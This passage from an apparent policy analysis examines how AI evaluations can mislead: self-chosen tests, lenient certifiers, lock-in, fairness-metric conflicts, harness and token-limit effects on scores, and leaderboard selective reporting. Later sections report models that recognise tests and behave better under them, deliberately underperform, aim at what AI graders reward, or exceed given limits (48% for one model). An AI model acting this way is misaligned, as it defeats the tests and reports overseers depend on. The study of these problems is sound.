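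Three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, objected in an open letter to the European Council, mainly because the most demanding obligations rest on the providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also signed. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with stronger measures if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

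The letter somewhat understates what the code already contains, since signatories normally have to use outside evaluators and the Commission can test a model itself. Its central point is still correct. The company selects the outside evaluators, decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip outside evaluation, and writes the report that the AI Office reads. None of the Commission's published actions so far shows whether it has the engineers to repeat a biology evaluation on a frontier model.

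Four months is a short time for enforcement, and regulators normally start by asking questions, so it would be unfair to conclude that the rules have failed.

### The developers' case for changing tests quickly

The developers argue that a fixed test would soon work poorly. Anthropic made this case most clearly in October 2024, when it stopped committing to tests specified in advance. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger alarms far below the real danger, and that its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one was impractical. It added that detailed methods become outdated as research moves on. OpenAI takes a similar view of safety cases, the structured arguments for safety that it wants to require before training continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers initial guidelines that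 the company expects to evolve.

The timing supports the case for letting developers choose their own tests. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public comment to citation. In that time, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy, Google revised its framework, and OpenAI published a new framework and began rewriting its old one. OpenAI also went from models at the High level for cyberattacks to one at the Critical level. A cyber test that a committee fixed in October 2025 would probably have been too easy by the time anyone could rely on it. Publishing a test can also weaken it, because its questions can end up in a model's training data.

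Some problems could not yet be tested when the first frameworks appeared, such as models recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Google now checks for this in its biology assessment, but a standard written in 2024 would probably have left it out.

The argument is strong for the content of tests (the particular questions, tasks and tools) but much weaker for the rest of a measurement standard. A standard also covers how many participants an uplift trial needs, how to report uncertainty, whether to set the pass mark before seeing the results and who may score the answers. These questions have stable answers, and drug regulators have dealt with most of them for decades while the drugs changed. A standard could set these rules and still let the virology questions be replaced every few months.

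Speed does not explain all the changes the companies have made. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to safeguards because competitors had made no similar commitment, not because a test had gone out of date. That is an argument for common rules, and the company makes it in its policy. It warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, using standards of evidence harmonised across countries.

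## Economic theory of self-chosen tests and of lock-in

Letting developers choose their own tests keeps the tests up to date, but economists have studied two risks. A company may pick the test that makes its product look good, and an industry may keep a poor test because switching has become expensive. Both risks depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### Reporting the best of several tests

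Suppose there are eight defensible tests for a hiring tool, which differ in their metric, the occupations they cover and how recruiters labelled the applications. A weak tool has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. The tool fails all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so it passes at least one with probability 83%. Its maker can run all eight and report only a pass without making a false statement. With four tests, the probability of at least one pass is still 59%.

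A buyer then learns very little from a pass. Suppose half the tools on the market are weak and a strong tool has a 90% chance of passing each test. If every company must take the same single test, 18% of the tools that pass are weak. If each company can choose among eight tests, 45% are weak, close to the 50% a buyer would get by picking at random.

Letting a company choose its test also inflates its score. Suppose the company measures recall on ten equally valid test sets and reports the highest result. If the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported score is about 3.1 points too high. For a tool that actually finds 72% of qualified applicants, the reported score would average just above 75%, the threshold in the earlier example.

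The company's advantage grows slowly with the number of tests, and the best of a hundred scores is only about 5 points too high. The noise in each test matters more. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of a test with 100 qualified applicants, the best of ten scores is 6.2 points too high. Companies therefore gain most from choosing their own tests when those tests are small and unreliable.

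Real tests overlap, which limits the gain, because two tests that use the same CVs will often make the same mistake about a tool. The table assumes that every pair of tests has the same correlation and that the errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation between tests | Chance that a weak tool passes at least one of eight | Average gain from reporting the best of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 3.1 points |
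| 0.5 | 58% | 2.2 points |
| 0.8 | 41% | 1.4 points |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

The gain in the last column shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. Even at ρ = 0.8, a weak tool has twice its original chance of passing. Also, if the shared CVs happen to be unusually easy, all ten scores will be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

A duty to publish every test run removes most of the problem. An authority that sees one pass and seven failures will not mistake the tool for a good one. It could require six passes out of eight. If the tests are independent, the weak tool would meet that requirement about once in 800 attempts and the strong tool 96% of the time. With ten published scores, a reader can take the average, which has a standard error of 0.6 points. Overlapping tests would make both checks less precise.

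Publication does not stop a company from trying out tests informally before the official run, or from tuning its product to the tests it plans to publish. The AI Act's rule on setting metrics in advance does not prevent this, because a company can run an informal trial before it sets the metrics and leave no report. A publication rule would therefore have to define what counts as a run, and ideally require companies to register each test before starting it.

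### Choosing a lenient certifier

A company can also choose who judges its product. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, asked which certifier a firm would pick if it could choose freely. A strict certifier approves less often, but buyers trust its approval more.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model. A buyer's benefit is U = a + b + c. Everyone can see a, the product's known appeal. Only the certifier learns b, the hidden quality, and c is any concession the firm makes to buyers, such as a lower price. The game has three stages:

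1. The firm picks a certifier and a concession.
2. The certifier learns b and endorses the product if U + απ ≥ 0, where π is the firm's profit and α is the weight the certifier gives to it.
3. Buyers see the endorsement, or its absence, and adopt the product if they expect U to be at least zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10 and that a is −2. Buyers with no other information expect a loss and refuse. A certifier that cares only about buyers endorses the product when b is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. The firm can do better with a more lenient certifier that endorses anything with b above −6. The average b among endorsed products is then +2, just enough to offset the poor appeal, so buyers still accept. The firm gets its endorsement 80% of the time, but half of the endorsed products leave buyers worse off.

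If a is −4, buyers need more reassurance, and the most lenient certifier they will believe endorses only 60% of the time. Firms with weaker products must therefore go to stricter certifiers or offer buyers more. If a is −2, a concession worth 1 unit to buyers would raise the chance of endorsement from 80% to 90%, and the firm would offer it if it cost less than a ninth of its profit.

This is fairly reassuring, because buyers discount a lenient certificate and the firms with the weakest proposals face the strictest examiners. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation cannot improve on the firm's own choice for mildly attractive proposals, and that partial regulation does harm when a proposal is attractive.

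The result depends on buyers knowing how lenient each certifier is and being free to refuse. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. The AI Act gives a certificate from any notified body the same legal effect, so the maker of a face-recognition system gains no legal advantage from choosing a strict one. Choosing a test is similar to choosing a certifier, and few employers can tell whether a hiring-tool company picked an easy test. The model also includes only the benefit to whoever adopts the product. Employers adopt hiring tools, but qualified applicants bear much of the harm when a tool wrongly rejects them.

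The evidence for the model comes from standards bodies to which companies bring their patented technology. Chiao and colleagues compiled data on nearly 60 of them, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. Bodies friendlier to these companies demanded fewer concessions from them, even after controlling for industry. The pattern was weaker in fields with few competing bodies. An extension of the model predicts this, because a friendly body with little competition may have to demand large concessions to make weak proposals acceptable to users. The sample includes only bodies that had survived, and none of it concerns safety tests. The finding about fields with few competing bodies still matters for AI, where the EU has few notified bodies and one committee writing the standards.

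### Would good firms expose the bad ones?

Some argue that none of this needs a regulator, because firms with good products will disclose their quality and buyers will infer that the others are worse. Economists call this idea unravelling, and *Certification Design with Common Values* traces it to work by Viscusi, Grossman, Hart and Milgrom between 1978 and 1981.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and every firm knows its own quality and can prove it. Buyers at first assume that a silent firm is average, at 50, so every firm above 50 has a reason to publish. Only firms below 50 then remain silent, so buyers lower their estimate of silent firms to 25, which gives firms between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.

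Disclosure is incomplete if it costs something. If proving quality costs the equivalent of 5 points, firms below 10 stay silent, because a firm at 10 would net 5 either way. Disclosure is also incomplete if some firms do not know their own quality, as Dye pointed out in 1985. Weak firms can then pass for uninformed ones, so a company that ran a bias test and disliked the result can pass for one that never ran it. If half the firms have never tested their product, every informed firm below about 41 stays silent. If only a tenth have never tested, the cut-off falls to 24.

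Buyers must also be suspicious enough when sellers stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information revealed favourable results and withheld unfavourable ones. Many of the players on the other side were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. An employer that buys a hiring tool once every few years gets little feedback. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the wider literature on why sellers do not disclose everything voluntarily.

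Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model firms that use what they know about a customer to decide what to disclose. They find that this selective disclosure can benefit both firms and customers, depending on how much the firms compete and how wary the customers are. A hospital and a bank may reasonably want different test results from the same AI developer.

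The most serious difficulty for AI is that unravelling requires a common scale. If one hiring-tool company publishes 91% plain accuracy and another publishes 80% recall, an employer cannot tell which product is better, and the company with the better tool cannot show that its rival's is worse by publishing its own score. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a measurement standard, because it works best once one exists.

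### How an early choice persists

The classic example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the type bars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without the jamming problem soon appeared. But touch typing spread in the late 1880s, and its teachers used QWERTY from the start. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

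David names three causes of QWERTY's lock-in. First, typewriters and typists' skills had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful, and each additional machine made QWERTY skills more useful, so costs fell with scale. Third, typists could not easily unlearn their training, although manufacturers could cheaply change the keys on their machines.

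Each cause of lock-in may have a counterpart in AI testing. A company's training data, contracts and reporting software may all be designed for one metric. The more companies report that metric, the more useful it is for comparison. Engineers who have spent two years raising a model's score on one test cannot transfer all of that work to another test.

Arthur (1983) models lock-in mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people use it. Half of the adopters prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Suppose the preference is worth 3 units and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by four adopters, every later adopter chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other, so its lead can only grow.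 This happens after sixteen adoptions on average. Chance decides which technology wins, and it may not be the one that would serve everyone best in the long run. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily reverse the outcome.

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, explain why an industry might fail to move from one standard to a better one. Users cannot all switch on the same day, so the first to switch are incompatible with everyone else for a while and bear most of the burden of the transition. Each user would prefer to switch later, and the move may never start. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia. They also describe the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which an industry moves too readily because those who switch ignore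 the losses of users left on the old standard. A small company that has just paid for a bias test could suffer such a loss if its larger competitors moved to a new metric.

### When a better test stops paying

Suppose a better test is worth 3 units to each company. Adopting it costs 1 unit at the start, but 4 units once the company has built its data, software and product around the first test.

| | Value of the better test | Cost of adopting it | Net result per company |
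|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| After building around the first test | 3 | 4 | −1 |

A company that adopts the better test early gains 2 units, but one that waits should keep the old test, because switching late would leave it 1 unit worse off. If the cost of switching rises by 1 unit a year, the net gain from switching falls to zero after two years.

Two obstacles can keep the old test in place, and they need different remedies. Suppose the better test is worth 3 units to each company, but only if most competitors use it too, since otherwise nobody can compare the results. At the outset, switching costs 1 unit, so a company that switches alone loses 1 unit, and nobody switches. A regulator can solve this by setting a common date. Once the switching cost has reached 4 units, a common date does not help, because each company would lose 1 unit even if they all switched together.

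Forcing the change at that point may still be right if other people benefit. If the better test also saves qualified applicants 2 units of harm per company, the total benefit is 5 units, which exceeds the cost of 4. No company will consider those 2 units unless a law or a customer makes it do so.

### The criticism of lock-in theory

The best-known critics of lock-in theory are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. In *The Fable of the Keys*, they report virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the Dvorak keyboard. Ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage in typing speed at between 2% and 6%, far below the 20–40% in an Apple advertisement that David quoted. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call QWERTY's supposed inefficiency a misconception. David's account of how QWERTY spread can still be correct, but it is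 poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad products.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases in which an early choice persists. The choice may have been as good as any other. It may turn out to be worse than an alternative, but if nobody could have known that at the time, it was regrettable rather than a mistake. Or people may have known of a better option that was worth its cost and failed to take it. They argue that only this last case is a market failure, and that it is rare.

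By this classification, the company that keeps the old test when switching costs 4 units acts efficiently, at least if nobody else is harmed. If there was an avoidable error, it came earlier, when the better test cost 1 unit to adopt and someone already knew it was better.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that people who see a better option can often profit by promoting it. They use a payoff table of Arthur's in which technology A pays the first adopter 10 and technology B pays 4, but B pays more once many people use it. They treat each technology as a site where firms can locate, with a single landowner. If 100 firms will eventually come, the owner of site A can afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting them and the owner of site B up to 2,090, so site B wins.

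They give the real example of video recorders. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years with its Betamax format. RCA then introduced VHS machines that could record for four hours, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

These arguments apply less well to tests. A buyer can see whether a recorder holds a whole film, but not whether a recall test used representative applications. And usually nobody owns a test method in a way that would repay the cost of persuading a whole industry to adopt it. In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". They also note that the law relies openly on precedent, so early choices might matter more there. This is relevant to test rules, which are partly law and partly market practice.

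The economic historian Douglas Puffert takes a position between the two camps in a book on railway gauges. According to a review quoted in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010), the people who chose gauges understood that early adoption would attract more adopters and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. AI test developers can work this out too, so the first widely used test may not be an accident.

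### What a provisional test can teach

The case for starting with an imperfect test is that people learn by using it. Arthur describes how supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once engineers had experience with real designs in flight. Similarly, a company that runs a recall test on real applications may discover that its recruiters disagree about who is qualified, or that the test does not work for nurses, which a committee that had never run the test might miss.

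Suppose a committee must choose between two tests, one worth 3 units to each company and the other worth nothing, and nobody knows which is which. If the committee picks one now, it is right half the time, so each company expects a benefit of 1.5 units, less an adoption cost of 1, for an expected gain of 0.5. If the committee instead lets companies try both for a year, it learns which is better, and each company gains 3 units minus the cost of adoption at that time. Waiting is better if that cost is below 2.5 units. If the cost has risen to 4, no company will want to adopt even the better test, because adoption would cost more than the test is worth.

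The benefit also depends on companies choosing different tests. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. Both effects favour whatever people tried first, so private users may stop experimenting too early, while a planner would keep testing the alternatives. If every company uses the same provisional test, the industry learns a lot about that test and almost nothing about the others. Using different tests produces more knowledge, provided companies publish the results, including failures.

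### What data could check

The theories disagree about facts that researchers can observe.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies select flattering tests | Published scores exceed the average of all plausible tests on the same product, most of all where tests are noisy and differ widely | Published scores lie above and below that average equally often |
| Publishing every run corrects this | The gap shrinks after such a duty takes effect | The gap stays the same, perhaps because selection has moved to informal trials |
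| Companies seek lenient certifiers when the law treats all certificates alike | Certifiers with high pass rates gain clients, and their clients' products fail more often later | Market share is unrelated to pass rates |
| Good firms expose the rest | Few firms stay silent, and buyers mark those down | Many firms stay silent, and buyers treat them as average |
| Sunk costs keep an old test in place | Firms that have used the old test longest switch last, even when all firms can move together | Firms switch whenever the gain exceeds the cost, however long they have used the old test |
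| Lack of coordination keeps an old test in place | Firms switch together once someone sets a common date, without a subsidy | A common date changes nothing unless the law compels the switch |

Researchers can rarely check the first claim directly, because companies seldom reveal the tests they ran and dropped. But outsiders can run a set of plausible tests on a model already on the market and measure how much the result depends on the choice of test.

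## Measurement studies of how the chosen test changes the result

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on the test by keeping the AI system the same and changing only the test. For the hiring tool, they can do this with simple arithmetic.

### One hiring tool under four fairness measures

Suppose the tool screens two groups of 100 applicants each. Group A has 50 qualified people, and the tool passes 40 of them along with 10 unqualified ones. Group B has 20 qualified people, and the tool passes 16 of them along with 4 unqualified ones.

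| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of qualified people whom the tool passes) | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 20, or 80% | Equal |
| Precision (share of passed people who are qualified) | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 20, or 80% | Equal |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants whom the tool passes) | 50 of 100, or 50% | 20 of 100, or 20% | B's rate is 40% of A's |
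| Share of unqualified people whom the tool passes | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% | A's rate is four times B's |

A company can call this tool fair if it reports recall or precision, but not if it reports the selection rate. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, and group B's is only 40%.

Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If the tool still passes 50 people from group A, the four-fifths rule requires it to pass at least 40 from group B. Only 20 people in group B are qualified, so at least half of those it passes from that group would be unqualified. If it keeps passing 20 people from group B, it can pass at most 25 from group A and would miss at least half of that group's qualified applicants.

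Two proofs show that conflicts like this are general. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg et al., 2016) considers three conditions: a given score means the same probability of being qualified in both groups, qualified people get the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people or the predictions are perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. If precision and recall are equal across groups but the share of qualified people differs, the error rates for unqualified people must differ too, as they do in the last row of the table.

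Both papers came out of a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because of its error rates, while its maker, Northpointe, defended it with precision figures, and both sets of figures could be correct.

There are good arguments for each measure. Recall matters most to a qualified applicant, and precision to the employer. The selection rate is more practical because nobody needs to decide who is qualified. If the recruiters who labelled the applications overlooked 20 good people in group B, and the tool rejected the same 20, its true recall for that group is 16 out of 40, or 40%, while the reported figure remains 80%. That mistake would not affect the selection rate, but the selection rate also counts any real difference in qualifications as a fault of the tool. The proofs do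 not establish which measure an authority should prefer, because that depends on whose errors matter most.

In this example, the measure that favours the maker is also the less certain one. Recall in group B is estimated from only 20 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%, which is too wide to confirm that the two groups are treated equally. The 30-point gap in selection rates has a margin of error of only about 13 points.

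### Two set-ups for ARC-AGI-3

Choices other than the metric also matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general reasoning. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players. A model plays through a "harness", the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what it remembers.

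In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, as it does in its own products. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

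ARC Prize then ran both kinds of set-up itself on the next model, GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. These are the scores on its semi-private games, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
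| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The set-up alone changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. The effort level greatly affects the score on the standard set-up but barely affects it on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less at every effort level.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% figure near the top. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. The two scores differ by 92 points. On the standard set-up alone the gain is 55 points, which is still very large, and the rest comes from the change of test.

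The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on the adapted set-up in November 2026, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). ARC Prize announced a score of 70.3% on the standard set-up, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Between the two versions of Astra, the best score rose by 7.6 points on the standard set-up and by 0.1 on the adapted one. An authority that wanted to know whether the new model was more capable would get a different answer from each set-up.

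Both set-ups are defensible. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that customers use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish results from both set-ups, clearly labelled. The AI Act ties accuracy to a system's intended purpose, so OpenAI's argument seems better when an authority judges a single product under the Act, but a buyer comparing two companies' products needs the standardised set-up.

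The theory of self-chosen tests predicts that published scores will exceed the average across plausible tests. OpenAI's 99.9% is the highest of the twelve scores in the table, which average about 72%. But OpenAI had argued publicly for these settings, with good reasons, before it released Astra, so the table is not evidence of bad faith. A less obvious problem is that OpenAI investigated the harness because a low score puzzled it, and it reports finding the same fault behind other surprisingly low scores. A company that investigates disappointing results and accepts pleasing ones will end up with inflated scores, even if every correction it makes is sound.

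The human comparison also depends on the measure. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the games, which makes the human score 100%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the efficiency measure the benchmark uses for models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% looks poor compared with 100% but respectable compared with 48%.

### How hard the testers try

Testers also decide how much computing a model may use on each task, usually by setting a limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The most thorough comparison is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The study covered three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model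 attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, ten times per task, for a total of about 24,000 runs.

The researchers kept the prompts, tools and software the same and raised the token limit far above the usual level. They also let the models submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. The table gives the average gains in points. The two gains overlap, so they cannot be added.

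| Benchmark | Usual limit (upper end) | Raised limit | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
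| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from a higher limit are large for mathematics and expert knowledge and negligible for software and medicine. The mathematics gain is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little partly because their usual limits were already high.

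HealthBench is the most instructive case for a regulator. More tokens barely helped, but counting the best of several answers added 14 points. Counting only the first or last answer instead lowered solve rates on most benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it for a worse one. A patient can't tell which answer was the good one, so the best-of-several score exaggerates how useful the model is as a medical adviser. The same scoring rule is realistic for dangerous cyber abilities, because a hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked.

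The token limit in a test can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an "80% time horizon" for cyber tasks, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could handle eight-hour hacking tasks, these models would be well below that threshold at the lower limit and well above it at the higher one.

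This is because long tasks use more tokens. The institute estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. No model finished the institute's 20-hour simulated network attack with less than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain more from a high limit than older ones, so a fixed limit increasingly understates progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

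A developer may therefore want a high or a low score, depending on the test. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 helps to sell the model, so the developer has a reason to find the best possible set-up. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities spares the developer costly safeguards, and the easiest way to get one is to spend less on the test. The EU code addresses this by requiring testers to try as hard as a real attacker, but it doesn't specify a number of tokens, and Anthropic has dropped the 1% figure that was in its first policy.

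None of these results shows that a company has set a low limit on purpose. High limits are expensive, and until late 2025 they rarely changed the results of cyber tests, according to UK AISI. A company that used a small limit in 2024 may have followed normal practice.

### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena was the best-known public ranking of chatbots in 2025. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The site calculated a score for each model from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. The calculation assumes that each model's results are a fair sample of its performance.

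Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that this assumption often failed. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, collected between January 2024 and April 2025. Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model anonymously and publish only the version they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

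To see how much this practice could help a company, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, so the difference is consistent with chance. A company that can hide the lower score can therefore move up the ranking by chance. In a second trial, two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

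If those margins are 95% intervals, then by a rough calculation the best score among 27 identical copies with the same noise would be about 20 points above the true one. Meta's versions were not identical, so some of the advantage from choosing the best would have come from real differences in quality. The researchers could not see the private versions' scores, so they could not measure how much any company gained.

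They also tested the effect of training on the leaderboard's own data by raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a test set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. A duty to publish every score would not remove this advantage, or the advantage from any other tuning to a known test.

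The lead researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after concluding that the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. They disclose this, and others can repeat their simple experiment of submitting identical copies. The study does not establish that Meta or Google meant to mislead anyone. Developers normally finish with several candidates and have to choose one, and the site's rules allowed them to do so privately. The researchers recommend a permanent record of every score and a published limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

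### What a benchmark score stands for

Developers and authorities want to know how a model will perform on work it has not seen, but a benchmark measures its performance on a fixed list of questions. Even an accurately reported score can therefore measure something other than what its name suggests. According to a summary by Future Ethics, a February 2026 NIST report on this problem finds that evaluators often rely on unstated assumptions, confuse accuracy on the benchmark's own questions with accuracy in general, and calculate confidence intervals that do not fit the quantity being estimated.

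The last two faults can change the verdict on the hiring tool. Suppose the tool assesses 100 qualified applicants five times each and passes the same 80 in every run. The maker has 500 decisions, 400 of them correct, for a recall of 80%. If it treats them as 500 independent results, the 95% interval is 76.5% to 83.5%, and the tool clears a threshold of 75%. But the repeated runs added no new applicants. For applicants in general, the evidence still consists of 100 people, so the interval is 72% to 88% and the test is inconclusive.

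The report proposes a type of statistical model that separates the sources of variation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found that such models can give more accurate estimates of uncertainty than simpler methods, and that they also estimate how difficult each question is. For the hiring tool, such a model would separate variation between runs from variation between applicants and show whether a few ambiguous CVs caused most of the errors.

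Statistical methods cannot determine whether a benchmark tests the right property. GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, includes a score for "alignment", which normally means that a model pursues the goals its makers and users intend. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting on healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz, whose article reports this result, calls the same model "pretty misaligned" because it tends to go beyond its instructions and to aim at whatever an AI grader will reward. This is his impression from users' reports, not a measurement. Still, caution with medical records and faithfulness to a user's wishes are different properties, and a company could truthfully report the score for one under a name that suggests both.

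His remark about graders raises a related doubt, because AI models now mark many tests. In the UK study, an older OpenAI model marked the answers for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. A model that has learned what such graders reward may score higher without giving better answers. The software benchmarks are much less exposed to this because they run the code and check whether it works.

Dangerous capabilities are even harder to capture in a single score. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development. It proposes two triggers for closer attention, one based on what a model can do and the other on how it performs in safety benchmarks. Using both makes sense because a model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses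 to share it poses a different risk from one that has the same knowledge and doesn't refuse. It would also mean choosing two sets of tests instead of one.

### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that the system behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and if a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result will overstate how well it behaves otherwise.

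The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of test sessions, the measured rate is 3%. With a more realistic test that it recognises only 20% of the time, the measured rate is 8%. Running the first test a thousand times would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 3% instead of 10%. If each new model is better at recognising tests, the models will appear to become safer even if their behaviour in real use never changes.

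OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a result that is hard to interpret for this reason. The company built a test of whether a model would go beyond the limits it had been given when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Either better behaviour or better recognition of tests could explain the improvement, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

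Researchers can check whether a model recognises that it is being tested by looking for signs of this in its reasoning, or by making the test resemble ordinary use and varying how realistic it is. The UK institute has been developing such methods, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach to testing alignment. These checks are much less mature than the comparisons of token limits, which anyone with enough money can repeat. A hiring tool that only sorts CVs is unlikely to need them, but one built on a frontier model might.

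### Official guidance on evaluation

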